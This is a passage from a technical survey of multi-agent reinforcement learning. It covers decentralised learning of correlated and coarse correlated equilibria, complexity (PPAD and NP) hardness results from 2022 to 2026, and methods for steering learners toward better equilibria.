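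In all three papers, the players still need a common random draw to carry out the output policy. The oracles are also a strong assumption. Cai and colleagues note that players could approximate them by sampling, but sampling noise would then limit the overall rate again.

### Learning from an aggregate

In some games, such as electricity markets and congested roads, players see their own rewards and a total, like overall demand, but not everyone's actions. A player's immediate reward depends on that total and its own action. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapted block-based V-learning to such games and proved a bound of H⁵SA/ε² episodes for CCE, but left CE as an open question. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, covered both CCE and CE.

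Each player in their method knows its own reward function and learns the total after every step. It can therefore calculate what each of its other actions would have earned immediately, given what the others did. It can't calculate which state those actions would have led to, so it learns about future rewards only for the action it took.

The total serves three purposes:

- The player updates its estimates of the immediate loss of every action at once, and uses the dividing trick only for the future part of the loss.
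- It forecasts the next immediate losses by averaging the losses in the current block so far.
- It adjusts the length of the blocks. When the total fluctuates a lot, the next block is longer, so the player collects more data before it changes its values. In a five-step game, each block is about 10% to 20% longer than the last, apart from rounding.

The bounds are H⁵SA/ε² episodes for CCE and H⁵SA²/ε² for CE, the same as for the best versions of V-learning. Mu and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the error within each long enough block, but the exponents stay the same because the total gives information only about immediate rewards. At the first of five steps, the immediate reward is at most a fifth of the maximum possible return. If a player could also predict the values of future states accurately from the total, its error within a block would no longer grow with the number of actions.

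### Ten households and a battery

Mu and colleagues tested the CCE version on a simulated electricity grid with ten households that have solar panels and share a battery. In each of five periods, a household consumes 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours. There are 59,049 joint actions, but only 30 probabilities are needed if each household tracks only its own. The price rises by 0.09 yuan per kilowatt-hour for each extra kilowatt-hour the households buy in total, so a household can work out total demand from the price.

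Each method ran for 20,000 episodes with five random seeds. The gap in the table is the most any household could gain over an episode if it alone changed its policy, on a scale where 0.1 equals 1 yuan. It is calculated for the final policies after training.

| Method | Average reward per household (yuan) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning with aggregate feedback | 12.87 | 0.332 |
| Block-based V-learning | 12.85 | 0.364 |
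| Block-based V-learning with adaptive blocks | 12.87 | 0.358 |
| The new method without aggregates in the policy updates | 12.77 | 0.372 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 14.63 | 0.812 |
| Fixed rule: consume more when renewable output is high | 13.00 | 1.678 |

Aggregate feedback reduced the gap by about 9% compared with block-based V-learning. Most of the benefit came from the policy updates, since adaptive blocks alone made little difference. But a gap of 0.332 means some household could still gain about 3.3 yuan, a quarter of the average reward, by deviating, so these policies are far from an equilibrium.

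The output policy, which replays the history with a common draw, had a much smaller gap of 0.138. Mu and colleagues didn't report this figure for the other methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether aggregate feedback improves the output policy. This gap, reached after 20,000 episodes, is better than the theory guarantees. With 39 states and three actions, the formula H⁵SA/ε² gives about 19 million episodes for ε = 0.138, even ignoring constants.

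Independent deep Q-learning, in which each household trained its own neural network and treated the others as part of the environment, earned about 14% more than V-learning and used a third as much power from fossil fuels. But its equilibrium gap was more than twice as large as V-learning's, so at least one household had a strong reason to abandon its policy. V-learning has no way to search for an equilibrium that would let the households keep some of that extra reward.

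## Limits on efficient learning, 2022 to 2026

V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in a reasonable number of episodes, but its output policy is awkward to use. The players' actions depend on the history of the episode, the players need a common random draw, and the guarantee assumes that they don't know their advice for later steps in advance. A simpler policy would use one fixed rule per state, private randomness, or a complete plan that each player can read before the game starts. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers proved that each of these simplifications can make an equilibrium as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

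### PPAD and what hardness means

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994. It contains search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check, but may be hard to find. In its model problem, End of the Line, a graph has 2ᵐ nodes, and each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute where a node's arrows come from and go to. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because the line from the given node cannot loop back on itself and must end somewhere. With m = 100, there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and nobody knows an efficient way to find such a node.

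An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for End of the Line, and so for every problem in PPAD. It is PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete, but a correlated equilibrium (CE) of a matrix game can be found in polynomial time by linear programming.

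These hardness results concern worst-case running time. If PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, no method solves every instance quickly, though a slower method may still solve them all and many instances may be easy. Value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium in most of the random turn-taking games that Zinkevich and colleagues generated in 2005, which is consistent with the hardness theorems. It is also easy to check whether a policy is an equilibrium. If the other players follow a stationary policy, a player faces an MDP, and solving it shows how much the player could gain by deviating. A designer can therefore run an algorithm that has no guarantee, such as CE-Q, and test whether the result is an equilibrium.

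### One rule for every visit to a state

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding stationary CCEs is PPAD-hard, even for two-player games in which the players take turns, the discount factor is 1/2, and some fixed approximation error is allowed.

In turn-based games, a stationary CCE becomes a Nash equilibrium if the players drop the referee and each randomises privately at its own states with the same probabilities. Only one player's action counts at each state, so the other player's part of the referee's draw doesn't affect the rewards or the next state. The referee also draws afresh at every visit, so a player's advice carries no information about what the opponent will do elsewhere. Every payoff therefore stays the same, including the payoff from every possible deviation, and since no player could gain by deviating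 from the CCE, none can gain now. Researchers call this equilibrium collapse. Correlation usually makes equilibria easier to compute, but it doesn't help with stationary policies in these games because the players never act at the same time.

The keep-or-send game, where each player's probability has to leave the other indifferent, suggests why stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues build games from many small groups of states, where the probability at one state forces the probability at another. Each group works like a gate in an electronic circuit. One kind, for example, forces a probability close to 1 when another is close to 0. The circuits contain loops, so nobody can work out the values one after another from the inputs. Finding a consistent set of values is PPAD-hard, and an equilibrium of the game would supply such a set.

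The construction is simpler when every state has its own player, a case that Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved hard at about the same time. With only two players, the rewards that steer a player in one gate can interfere with that player's incentives in another, so Daskalakis and colleagues had to rearrange the circuit to prevent this.

Their strongest theorem concerns "perfect" equilibria, in which no player can gain much by deviating from any starting state. For equilibria that need to meet this condition only from the game's actual starting state, they proved hardness for errors that shrink in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states. Hardness at a fixed error depended on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which is that finding values for a circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed share of the gates may be wrong. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal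 Bundles* (2026) proves that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the original, more demanding version. With that proof, hardness at a fixed error no longer rests on a conjecture.

### Policies that change with time

The difficulty disappears if the policy may depend on the step as well as the state. At a discount factor of 1/2, the steps after the tenth carry less than a thousandth of the total weight, so the players can treat the game as ending there. They solve a linear program for each state at the last step, use the resulting values at the step before, and work back to the start. Each stage game then depends only on stage games already solved.

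That calculation requires knowing the game. Learning such a policy from experience is harder, and until 2022 the available methods either needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the number of players or, like V-learning, produced policies that depend on the history. Daskalakis and colleagues filled the gap with an algorithm named SPoCMAR. Its players maintain a policy cover, a list of joint policies that between them reach the states found so far. They work in rounds:

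1. The players start with the last step and work backwards.
2. For step h, they follow each policy in the cover, and also a completely random one, until they reach step h. There each player chooses its action with its own bandit algorithm. They repeat this for many episodes.
3. The bandit algorithm's payoff is the immediate reward plus the value already estimated for the next state. States that the players have not explored enough count as having the highest possible value.
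4. When the players have finished step 1, they combine the policies that their bandit algorithms used into one joint policy and test it in fresh episodes.
5. If the test reaches a new pair of state and step often enough, they add the policy to the cover and begin another round. Otherwise they stop, and the policy is the output.

The players don't need to find every state. Suppose ten players have five actions each, and they can reach some state only by playing one particular joint action out of 9,765,625. Finding that state would take millions of attempts, but the equilibrium condition doesn't require it, because no player can get there by deviating alone. If a single player can reach an unexplored state, the high value in point 3 rewards that player for doing so, and its bandit algorithm learns to go there.

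SPoCMAR needs about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes for an ε-approximate CCE, in the same notation as V-learning's bounds. For ten states, five steps, five actions and ε = 0.1, that is 49 trillion episodes, compared with 16 million for V-learning. The central learner that V-learning improved on needed 61 trillion with ten players, so SPoCMAR hardly helps at that size. With twenty players, the central learner needs nearly ten million times as many episodes as with ten, while SPoCMAR needs about the same number. A different algorithm by Qiwen Cui, Kaiqing Zhang and Simon Du later reduced the factor 1/ε³ to 1/ε². SPoCMAR's players also need common random numbers throughout learning, whereas V-learning's players need them only after learning.

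### When one player controls the transitions

The 2023 proof left open whether correlated equilibria are hard to find in their own right, or only in games where they amount to Nash equilibria. In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues answered this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* using single-controller games, where all players' actions affect the rewards but only one player, the controller, determines the next state. Finding a stationary perfect CCE in these games is PPAD-complete for any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16, even with two players and two actions each.

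Their construction also imitates a circuit. The second player earns 1 whenever it matches the controller's action, so it learns to copy the controller. The controller earns 1 whenever the second player chooses action 1. The controller's action does not affect its immediate reward, so it chooses based only on the states its action leads to.

One gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. At its output state, the controller's action 0 leads to the gate's input state, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. The discount factor is 1/16, and the rewards are scaled so that the largest possible total is 1. If the second player chooses 1 at the input state with probability at most 1/4, that state is worth at most 15/16 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 19/64, or about 0.30, so the controller prefers the final state and plays 1. If the probability is at least 3/4, the input state is worth at least 15/16 × 3/4 = 45/64,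 or about 0.70, so the controller plays 0. The second player copies the controller, so the output state represents the opposite bit from the input state.

These games do have equilibria that rely on correlation. At one state in one example, the referee draws (0, 0) with probability 4/5 and (1, 1) with probability 1/5, so the players always match. If they drew separately with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time. The second player would then do better by always choosing 0, which would match the first player's choice 80% of the time.

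An earlier algorithm efficiently finds a stationary Nash equilibrium in any single-controller game where coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria. A hard example of a single-controller game therefore cannot have this property unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

The players can also avoid the difficulty by drawing one common random number before the game begins and using it to select a stationary policy for each player. In single-controller games, no-regret learning finds a CCE of this kind efficiently. The common number correlates the players' actions across all visits to a state. In Battle of the Sexes, for instance, they might always choose (A, A) or always choose (B, B), depending on the number. Finding a CCE is hard only if the referee must draw afresh at every visit from the same probabilities.

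### Learning without a common draw

In V-learning, players act independently during learning, but the algorithm does not guarantee them low regret. Regret here means how much a player could have gained on average by using the best single policy in every episode, including policies that react to the history of the episode. If V-learning guaranteed low regret for every player, the record of play would already be a CCE, and the players would not need the common draw.

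Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret for every player unless Nash equilibria can be found efficiently. Independent players randomize separately, so each episode produces one product policy. If all players have low regret after T episodes, a random choice among the T product policies is an approximate CCE. Finding any CCE of this form, with a reasonably small T, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game.

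The rock-paper-scissors CCE in which the players always tie illustrates the idea behind the proof. It mixes three product policies: both players choose rock, both choose paper, or both choose scissors. If the game lasts ten rounds with one of the three policies in use throughout, a player who sees the opponent choose rock in round 1 knows which policy it is and can win the other nine rounds by playing paper.

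Foster and colleagues turn any two-player matrix game into a stochastic game by repeating it many times, with a state that records the last joint action. If the players follow a mixture of T policies, a player who deviates can infer from the opponent's moves which policy is probably in use. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of T. From then on, the player can predict the opponent's probabilities and respond to them. The mixture can therefore be an equilibrium only if, for some policy, state and step, the two players' separate probabilities are close to a Nash equilibrium of the original matrix game. An algorithm could find those probabilities by checking every policy, state and step.

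Their three theorems cover different situations:

| Policies | Players | What the theorem rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on state and step | 2 | Low regret for all players in polynomial time | PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| May depend on the history | 3 | The same | The same, also for randomised algorithms |
| May depend on the history, game unknown | Many | Low regret without exponentially many samples in the number of players | None |

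The second theorem needs a third player because policies that depend on the history can contain threats. If player 1 exploits player 2's predictable moves, player 2 can switch to actions that hurt player 1, who may then no longer benefit from deviating. Foster and colleagues add a "kibitzer", a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the other players and an alternative action. It receives whatever that player would have gained by switching, and the player loses the same amount. The others cannot punish the kibitzer, because it can earn at least 0 whatever they do.

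The corresponding question for two players remains open. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone found an efficient algorithm for computing Nash equilibria of repeated two-player matrix games. It relies on threats in the same way as FolkEgal.

The theorems don't contradict V-learning's guarantees, because V-learning's output policy is a mixture of far more than T product policies. Foster and colleagues bound the number by K^(KHS+1), where K is the number of learning episodes. For 1,000 episodes, ten states and five steps, the bound is about 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰³. The players never have to list these policies, because the common random numbers select one of them, a piece at a time, during the episode.

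Players who share a random draw can also achieve low regret easily. For example, in a run of a million episodes, they can use V-learning for the first 10,000 and then play its output policy for the remaining 990,000.

The practical consequences of these proofs depend on the sizes of the games they cover. The two-player theorem applies to lists of fewer than exp(ε²√n/32) policies, where n is a bound on the number of states, steps and actions. For ε = 0.1, with total rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem covers runs of a million episodes only when n is at least about two billion. Smaller games may also be hard, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

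Low regret against policies that ignore the history is a weaker guarantee than low regret against all policies, but independent learners can achieve it in some games. Liad Erez and colleagues gave a method for this in 2022, under restrictions on the game. Foster and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the guarantee with a game of two steps and one state. Player 2 chooses action 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. Player 1 earns 1/2 in the first step if player 2 chose action 1, and 1/2 in the second step for matching player 2. Every policy that ignores the history earns 1/2 on average. A player who infers player 2's action from the first reward always matches in the second step and earns 3/4 on average.

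### Independent learning in discounted games

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues published an algorithm and a lower bound for independent learners in discounted games. The players share no randomness, send no messages and don't see one another's policies. In the basic version, after every episode, each player learns the exact expected cost of each of its actions in every state, given what the others are doing.

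A player's regret at step 5 depends on how often it would have reached each state by then, which depends on what the others did at steps 1 to 4. If the others change their policies for those steps quickly, the player's objective at step 5 changes quickly too, a problem that doesn't arise in matrix games. The algorithm therefore has players learn slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones. In a game with two steps and 10,000 episodes, the learning rate at the second step is about 52 times the rate at the first. CNRQ also uses different speeds, but for regrets and Q-values instead of early and late steps.

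The equilibrium gap shrinks like T^(−3/(3H+1)) over T episodes. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 215 times as many episodes in a game with two steps, and about 215,000 times as many in a game with five. For the same tenfold reduction, V-learning needs 100 times as many episodes in either game.

Discounting limits the exponent because the players can ignore steps far enough in the future. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps they must consider grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes grows roughly like (1/ε) raised to the power log(1/ε). This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

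The bound on the number of episodes is still very large. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and ε = 0.1, the players must consider 6 steps at a discount factor of 0.5 and 51 steps at 0.9. Leaving out a large constant, the bound is about 170 million episodes for 6 steps and more than 10⁶⁶ for 51.

The lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which is that End of the Line takes exponential time in the worst case. This is stronger than the usual assumption that it takes longer than any polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues take Foster and colleagues' repeated matrix game and stop it after a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of actions. The players then stay in a final state. That many rounds are enough for a deviating player to identify the policy in use, but few enough that discounting reduces the last rewards only by a polynomial factor.

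It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a polynomially long list of separately played policies whose mixture is a sufficiently accurate CCE. The required accuracy becomes finer as the game grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast learning to a fixed accuracy such as 1%. It also doesn't apply to players who share a random draw. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave a gap between their two bounds and ask whether a resource weaker than shared randomness might be enough for efficient learning.

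A second version of the algorithm works when the players see only the states and their own actions and costs. They keep the same policies for a block of episodes, estimate the costs from that block, and then update. The guarantee for this version requires every state to have at least some minimum probability of being reached whenever all players explore a little. Many games with rarely visited states don't meet this condition.

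Yorulmaz and colleagues tested both versions on four small games: a chain of Battles of the Sexes, a routing game, a public goods game, and a game where players can fall into a trap. The gap fell in all four, in runs of 1,000 episodes for the basic version and 500,000 for the version with limited feedback. These games are favourable cases because every state came up with probability at least 0.05 whatever the players did.

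### Advice that arrives too early

The referee in a stationary CE gives advice one state at a time. It might be more convenient to give each player its complete policy before the game starts. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a traffic coordinator who sends whole routes to self-driving cars before they leave. They show that an equilibrium under step-by-step advice can stop being an equilibrium when the players see all their advice in advance.

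In their example, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 5/4 or enter Battle of the Sexes, where the referee plans to toss a fair coin between (A, A), worth 2 to player 1, and (B, B), worth 1. Entering is worth 3/2 to player 1 on average, more than 5/4, so a referee working backwards from the last step advises player 1 to enter. This is sound if the referee tosses the coin after player 1 has entered, because by the time player 1 hears "B", the 5/4 is no longer available and playing B is the best it can do.

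Now suppose player 1 receives its whole policy at the start. If the policy is "enter, then play A", player 1 expects 2 and enters. If it is "enter, then play B", player 1 expects 1 and takes the 5/4 instead. It earns (2 + 5/4)/2 = 13/8 on average rather than the plan's 3/2, so the original plan isn't an equilibrium. The coin toss also no longer gives a fair result, because the players reach Battle of the Sexes only when the outcome will be player 1's favourite.

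A shared random seed has the same weakness if a player's program can compute the next coin toss before deciding whether to enter, because the program can then leave whenever the toss will be unfavourable. Drawing a new common random number only when the players reach the state avoids this, but requires a source of common randomness throughout the game.

### Equilibria whose advice is always worth the same

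Anagnostides and colleagues fix the backward calculation by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a constant-expectation CE, a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same whatever the advice, so knowing its future advice gives player 1 no reason to avoid a state. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, because a player who randomises must be indifferent among the actions it uses. The fair coin in Battle of the Sexes does not meet it, because player 1 expects 2 when advised to play "A" and 1 when advised to play "B".

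The constant-expectation condition excludes some good equilibria. In Battle of the Sexes, (A, A) and (B, B) both qualify, but they pay the players unequally. All the other constant-expectation CEs pay both players the same amount, between 2/3 and 1. In the best of them, the referee draws (A, A), (A, B) and (B, B) with probability 1/3 each. A player who hears its favourite action matches half the time, for an expected payoff of 2 × 1/2 = 1, and a player who hears the other action always matches and gets 1. A fair coin toss between (A, A) and (B, B) would pay each player 1.5 on average, but the condition excludes it. If player 1 can take a certain 5/4 instead of playing, it will enter only if the equilibrium is (A, A), because the equal-payoff equilibria that meet the condition pay at most 1.

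The complete method works as follows:

1. Start with the last step and work backwards.
2. In each state, form the stage game from the immediate rewards and the players' values for the next states.
3. Guess a constant payoff for each player from a grid with spacing ε/H, and use a linear program to look for a CE in which every piece of advice is worth that much, to within the spacing. Try other guesses until one works.
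4. Use the guessed payoffs as the values of the state.
5. Before the game, draw a joint action for every state and step, and give each player its own parts.

The draws in point 5 must be independent. If they are, a player who reads its advice for one state learns nothing about the others' advice in any other state, so it faces an ordinary MDP and cannot gain more than ε by any deviation.

The method takes more computing time than finding an ordinary CE, which needs one linear program per state. With five steps, ε = 0.1 and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the grid has 51 payoff levels per player, so a two-player game needs up to 2,601 linear programs per state and a ten-player game up to about 10¹⁷. The method also requires full knowledge of the game and a central computer. Anagnostides and colleagues leave a decentralised learning version to future work.

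They also prove that much of this difficulty is unavoidable when the advice for different states is drawn independently. In that case, finding an equilibrium that still holds when players receive advice early is PPAD-hard, even in games with two steps. One version of the theorem covers games with many players who have two actions each, at an error of about 1/(3072n) for n + 1 players. Another covers three players and only a few states, but requires exponentially small errors. Whether correlating the advice across states would avoid this difficulty is an open question.

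*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that computing even an approximate CE is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player chooses a point from a region bounded by linear constraints instead of an action from a short list. For extensive-form games, which include games with hidden information such as poker, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) proves that finding a CE with advice given in advance is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. Nobody has yet proved that it is equally hard.

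## Steering learners towards better equilibria, 2007 to 2026

V-learning and its successors guarantee only that players cannot gain by deviating, so players may still end up at a poor equilibrium. One remedy is to choose the best equilibrium at every state, as the utilitarian rule in correlated Q-learning does. But this can lead to a worse outcome over the whole game, even with a single solver, exact payoffs and no ties.

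### The best equilibrium at each state can be the wrong one

Take an invented game with two steps. The players start with a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, they move to state G; otherwise they move to state B. In either state they play the same coordination game, in which each chooses "high" or "low". Each gets 3 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if their choices differ. Then the game ends.

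The utilitarian rule selects (high, high) in both states, so each state is worth 3 to each player. The table compares the first-step payoffs plus these later values with the payoffs when the players use (low, low) in state B.

| First step | (high, high) in B | (low, low) in B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
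| Both defect | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

If the players play (high, high) in state B, each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get a total of 4 each. If they play (low, low) in B, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 6, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and gives each player 6. The players then never reach B, so playing the worse equilibrium there doesn't lower their payoffs.

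The egalitarian, republican and libertarian rules fail in the same way, because (high, high) is the best outcome in B for both players. Any equilibrium in B worth at most 2 to each player, such as a coin toss between (high, high) and (low, low), would support cooperation. If the players discount the second step by γ, defecting gains 1 now and loses 2γ later under the threat of (low, low), so the threat deters defection when γ is at least 1/2.

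The threat doesn't require memory, because being in state B shows that somebody defected. In Munoz de Cote and Littman's Prisoner's Dilemma grid, the state didn't show whether anyone had defected, so no stationary policy could punish a defector.

The idea goes back to a 1985 study of finitely repeated games by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna. They proved that if every player gets different payoffs at different equilibria of the stage game, then, under a further technical condition, enough repetitions can support almost any average payoffs above what each player can guarantee itself. The players use the good equilibria in the last rounds to reward earlier cooperation and the bad ones to punish defection. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players who know when the repeated game will end cannot reward or punish each other this way, and they defect throughout.

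This kind of threat may fail if the players can talk after a defection. Once they are in state B, both would rather play high and will agree to do so. If they expect this at the start, they will defect. A designer therefore needs a referee that keeps recommending (low, low) even though both players would prefer to play high.

Finding such policies also requires comparing choices across states. Two deterministic equilibria in each of 20 states give about a million combinations, and a method that considers each state separately cannot identify which combinations make cooperation possible earlier.

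### One equilibrium for every game: maximum entropy

A more modest aim is to give every stage game exactly one solution. In 2007, Luis Ortiz, Robert Schapire and Sham Kakade proposed choosing the CE with the highest entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the joint actions. This CE is unique because if two different CEs shared the highest entropy, an equal mixture of them would also be a CE, with even higher entropy.

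In Battle of the Sexes, the maximum-entropy CE gives these probabilities:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0.297 | 0.258 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0.148 | 0.297 |

Each player's expected payoff is about 0.89, which is better than the 2/3 from the mixed Nash equilibrium but well below the 1.5 from a fair coin toss between (A, A) and (B, B). The players fail to match about 41% of the time because maximizing entropy spreads probability over all the joint actions, including the bad ones.

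A designer could instead maximise the total payoff first and use entropy only to break ties. In Battle of the Sexes that gives the fair coin. But if player 2's payoff at (B, B) rises slightly above 2, maximising the total payoff selects only (B, B), and player 1's value drops from 1.5 to 1. Maximising entropy alone avoids this jump, because small changes to the game's payoffs change its solution only slightly.

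Choosing the maximum-entropy CE can still make values jump. In the earlier cooperate-or-defect game, when the defector's payoff is 3, this CE is an equal mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player's value is 2. When the payoff rises to 3.01, mutual defection becomes the only CE and each player's value falls to 1. So a unique solution for every stage game is not enough to make the Q-update a contraction.

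Maximum entropy has a computational advantage when there are many players. Let gᵢ(a, j) be what player i would gain by switching to action j when the joint action is a. When every joint action has positive probability, the solution has the form

p(a) ∝ exp(−Σ λᵢ(aᵢ, j) gᵢ(a, j)), summed over players i and alternative actions j,

with one non-negative weight λᵢ for each rationality constraint. Joint actions that tempt players to deviate therefore get less probability. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions but only 200 weights. In Battle of the Sexes, just two of the weights are above zero, both equal to (ln 2)/5, or about 0.14.

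### Why the best equilibrium can be hard to find

Given the full payoff table, linear programming efficiently finds the CE with the highest total payoff, but in large games the table is too big to write down. Suppose 100 players form a network, each with two actions and a payoff that depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours. A list of 1,600 numbers describes the game, but the full payoff table covers about 10³⁰ joint actions.

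Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that, for many classes of games with short descriptions, an algorithm can compute a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the description. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in several of these classes. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would lead to efficient methods for a large family of problems, including the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

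Finding the best equilibrium can be harder than finding one, as a network of radio operators shows. Each operator chooses one of two channels and earns 1 for every neighbour on the other channel, so the total payoff is twice the number of neighbouring pairs on different channels. An assignment that separates as many pairs as possible is an equilibrium, because any switch that raised an operator's payoff would separate more pairs. No CE can have a higher total. Finding such an assignment means solving the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard even when every operator has three neighbours.

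Finding some equilibrium, however, is easy. The operators switch one at a time, each only when it benefits from switching, and every switch increases the number of separated pairs by at least one. There are only 150 pairs among the 100 operators, so they stop after at most 150 switches.

In 2015, Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett went further, proving that for some games with short descriptions, it is NP-hard to compute any CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one. So no efficient learning rule can guarantee a good equilibrium in every such game, unless NP-hard problems are easier than almost everyone believes. Like the PPAD results, these theorems concern worst cases.

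### Letting mistakes choose

Greenwald and Hall proposed another approach as future work: letting random mistakes select the equilibrium. Players usually play a best response to a sample of past plays but occasionally choose an action at random. They never settle permanently, because enough mistakes in a short time can push them from one equilibrium to another. As mistakes become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time at equilibria that are hard to leave and easy to reach. Game theorists call such equilibria stochastically stable.

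In a game called Stag Hunt, each player hunts stag or hare. Hare pays 3 whatever the other does. Stag pays 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes in which the players match are equilibria. Suppose each player responds to the other's last ten plays:

- A stag hunter switches to hare if the other hunted hare at least 3 times. At a mistake rate of 1%, ten plays contain that many mistakes with a probability of about 1 in 9,000.
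- A hare hunter switches to stag if the other hunted stag at least 8 times. The probability of that many mistakes is about 1 in 200 trillion.

The players therefore spend almost all their time hunting hare, although both would get a higher payoff from hunting stag together. Hare is the risk-dominant choice, meaning it is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Such a player expects a payoff of 3 from hare and 2 from stag. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists this preference for the risk-dominant equilibrium among the known failures of noisy independent learning. Greenwald's adaptive players also settled on the safer action with the lower payoff.

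In Battle of the Sexes, the two deterministic equilibria are mirror images, so mistakes don't make either one more likely. The players alternate between long periods at each, and making mistakes rarer doesn't lead them to spend more time at one than the other, as long as both players are equally likely to err at either equilibrium.

### Single-bit feedback

Mistakes can steer players towards higher welfare if the mistake rate depends on how well the players are doing. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, trace this approach to Pradelski and Young (2012) and Marden and colleagues (2014). Those earlier learning rules favour Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player could get more without another getting less. However, they apply to repeated matrix games, and their guarantees cover only the very long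 run.

Kiremitci and colleagues extended the idea to stochastic games. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The only information it gets about the other agents is one bit from each of them at the end of every phase. The agents also have to agree on when phases begin and on a number ξ between 0 and 1.

1. Each agent draws a deterministic stationary policy at random, which fixes one action for every state. It follows this policy for a phase of a few hundred steps, with occasional random actions.
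2. The others' policies are also fixed during the phase, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP. It estimates the value U of its own policy and the value of its best response.
3. If the best response is better by more than a set tolerance, the agent broadcasts 0, meaning "discontent".
4. Otherwise it broadcasts 1, meaning "content", with probability ξ^(C − U), where C is at least as large as any value it could get. If the draw fails, it broadcasts 0.
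5. If everyone broadcast 1, each agent adds one to the count for the policy it has just used.
6. After a set number of phases, each agent commits to its policy with the highest count.

The agents' draws in point 4 are independent, so the probability that two agents are both content is ξ^(C − U₁) × ξ^(C − U₂) = ξ^(2C − (U₁ + U₂)). This probability rises with the total value, although neither agent knows the other's value. Agents can apply a weight or a logarithm to their values before using them in the formula. With logarithms, the counts favour the equilibrium with the highest product of values, which penalises very unequal outcomes.

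The method judges whole policies, so it can find the cooperative equilibrium in the two-step game that defeats the utilitarian rule. Each player has 8 policies there, which makes 64 joint policies. Set ξ = 1/2 and C = 7, and assume exact estimates. In 64,000 phases, each joint policy comes up about 1,000 times, and the counts are roughly these:

| Joint policy | Value to each player | Times both are content |
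|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, high in G, low in B | 6 | 250 |
| Defect, high in B (four versions, which differ only in G) | 4 | 16 for each version |
| Defect, low in B (four versions) | 2 | 1 for each version |
| All others | – | 0 |

Cooperation with (high, high) in B never scores, because each player finds it could get 7 by defecting. Both players therefore commit to cooperating by playing high in G and threatening to play low in B.

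### What single-bit feedback costs

Kiremitci and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with three agents, three states and three actions, which have 19,683 deterministic joint policies. The agents explored for a million phases of 200 to 250 steps, or at least 200 million steps, so each joint policy came up about 51 times on average. In one set of games, the agents ignored incentives and looked for the highest welfare, measured as a total or a product. In the other, no agent could gain more than 0.001 by switching. Averaged over 50 runs, the welfare of the policies with the highest counts approached the best available value in both sets.

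A second version of the algorithm mixes exploring with using the best policies found so far. At the start of each phase, each agent sends a bit showing whether it has chosen to explore, and all the agents explore if any of them has chosen to. This version explored in about 620,000 of its million phases and improved more gradually.

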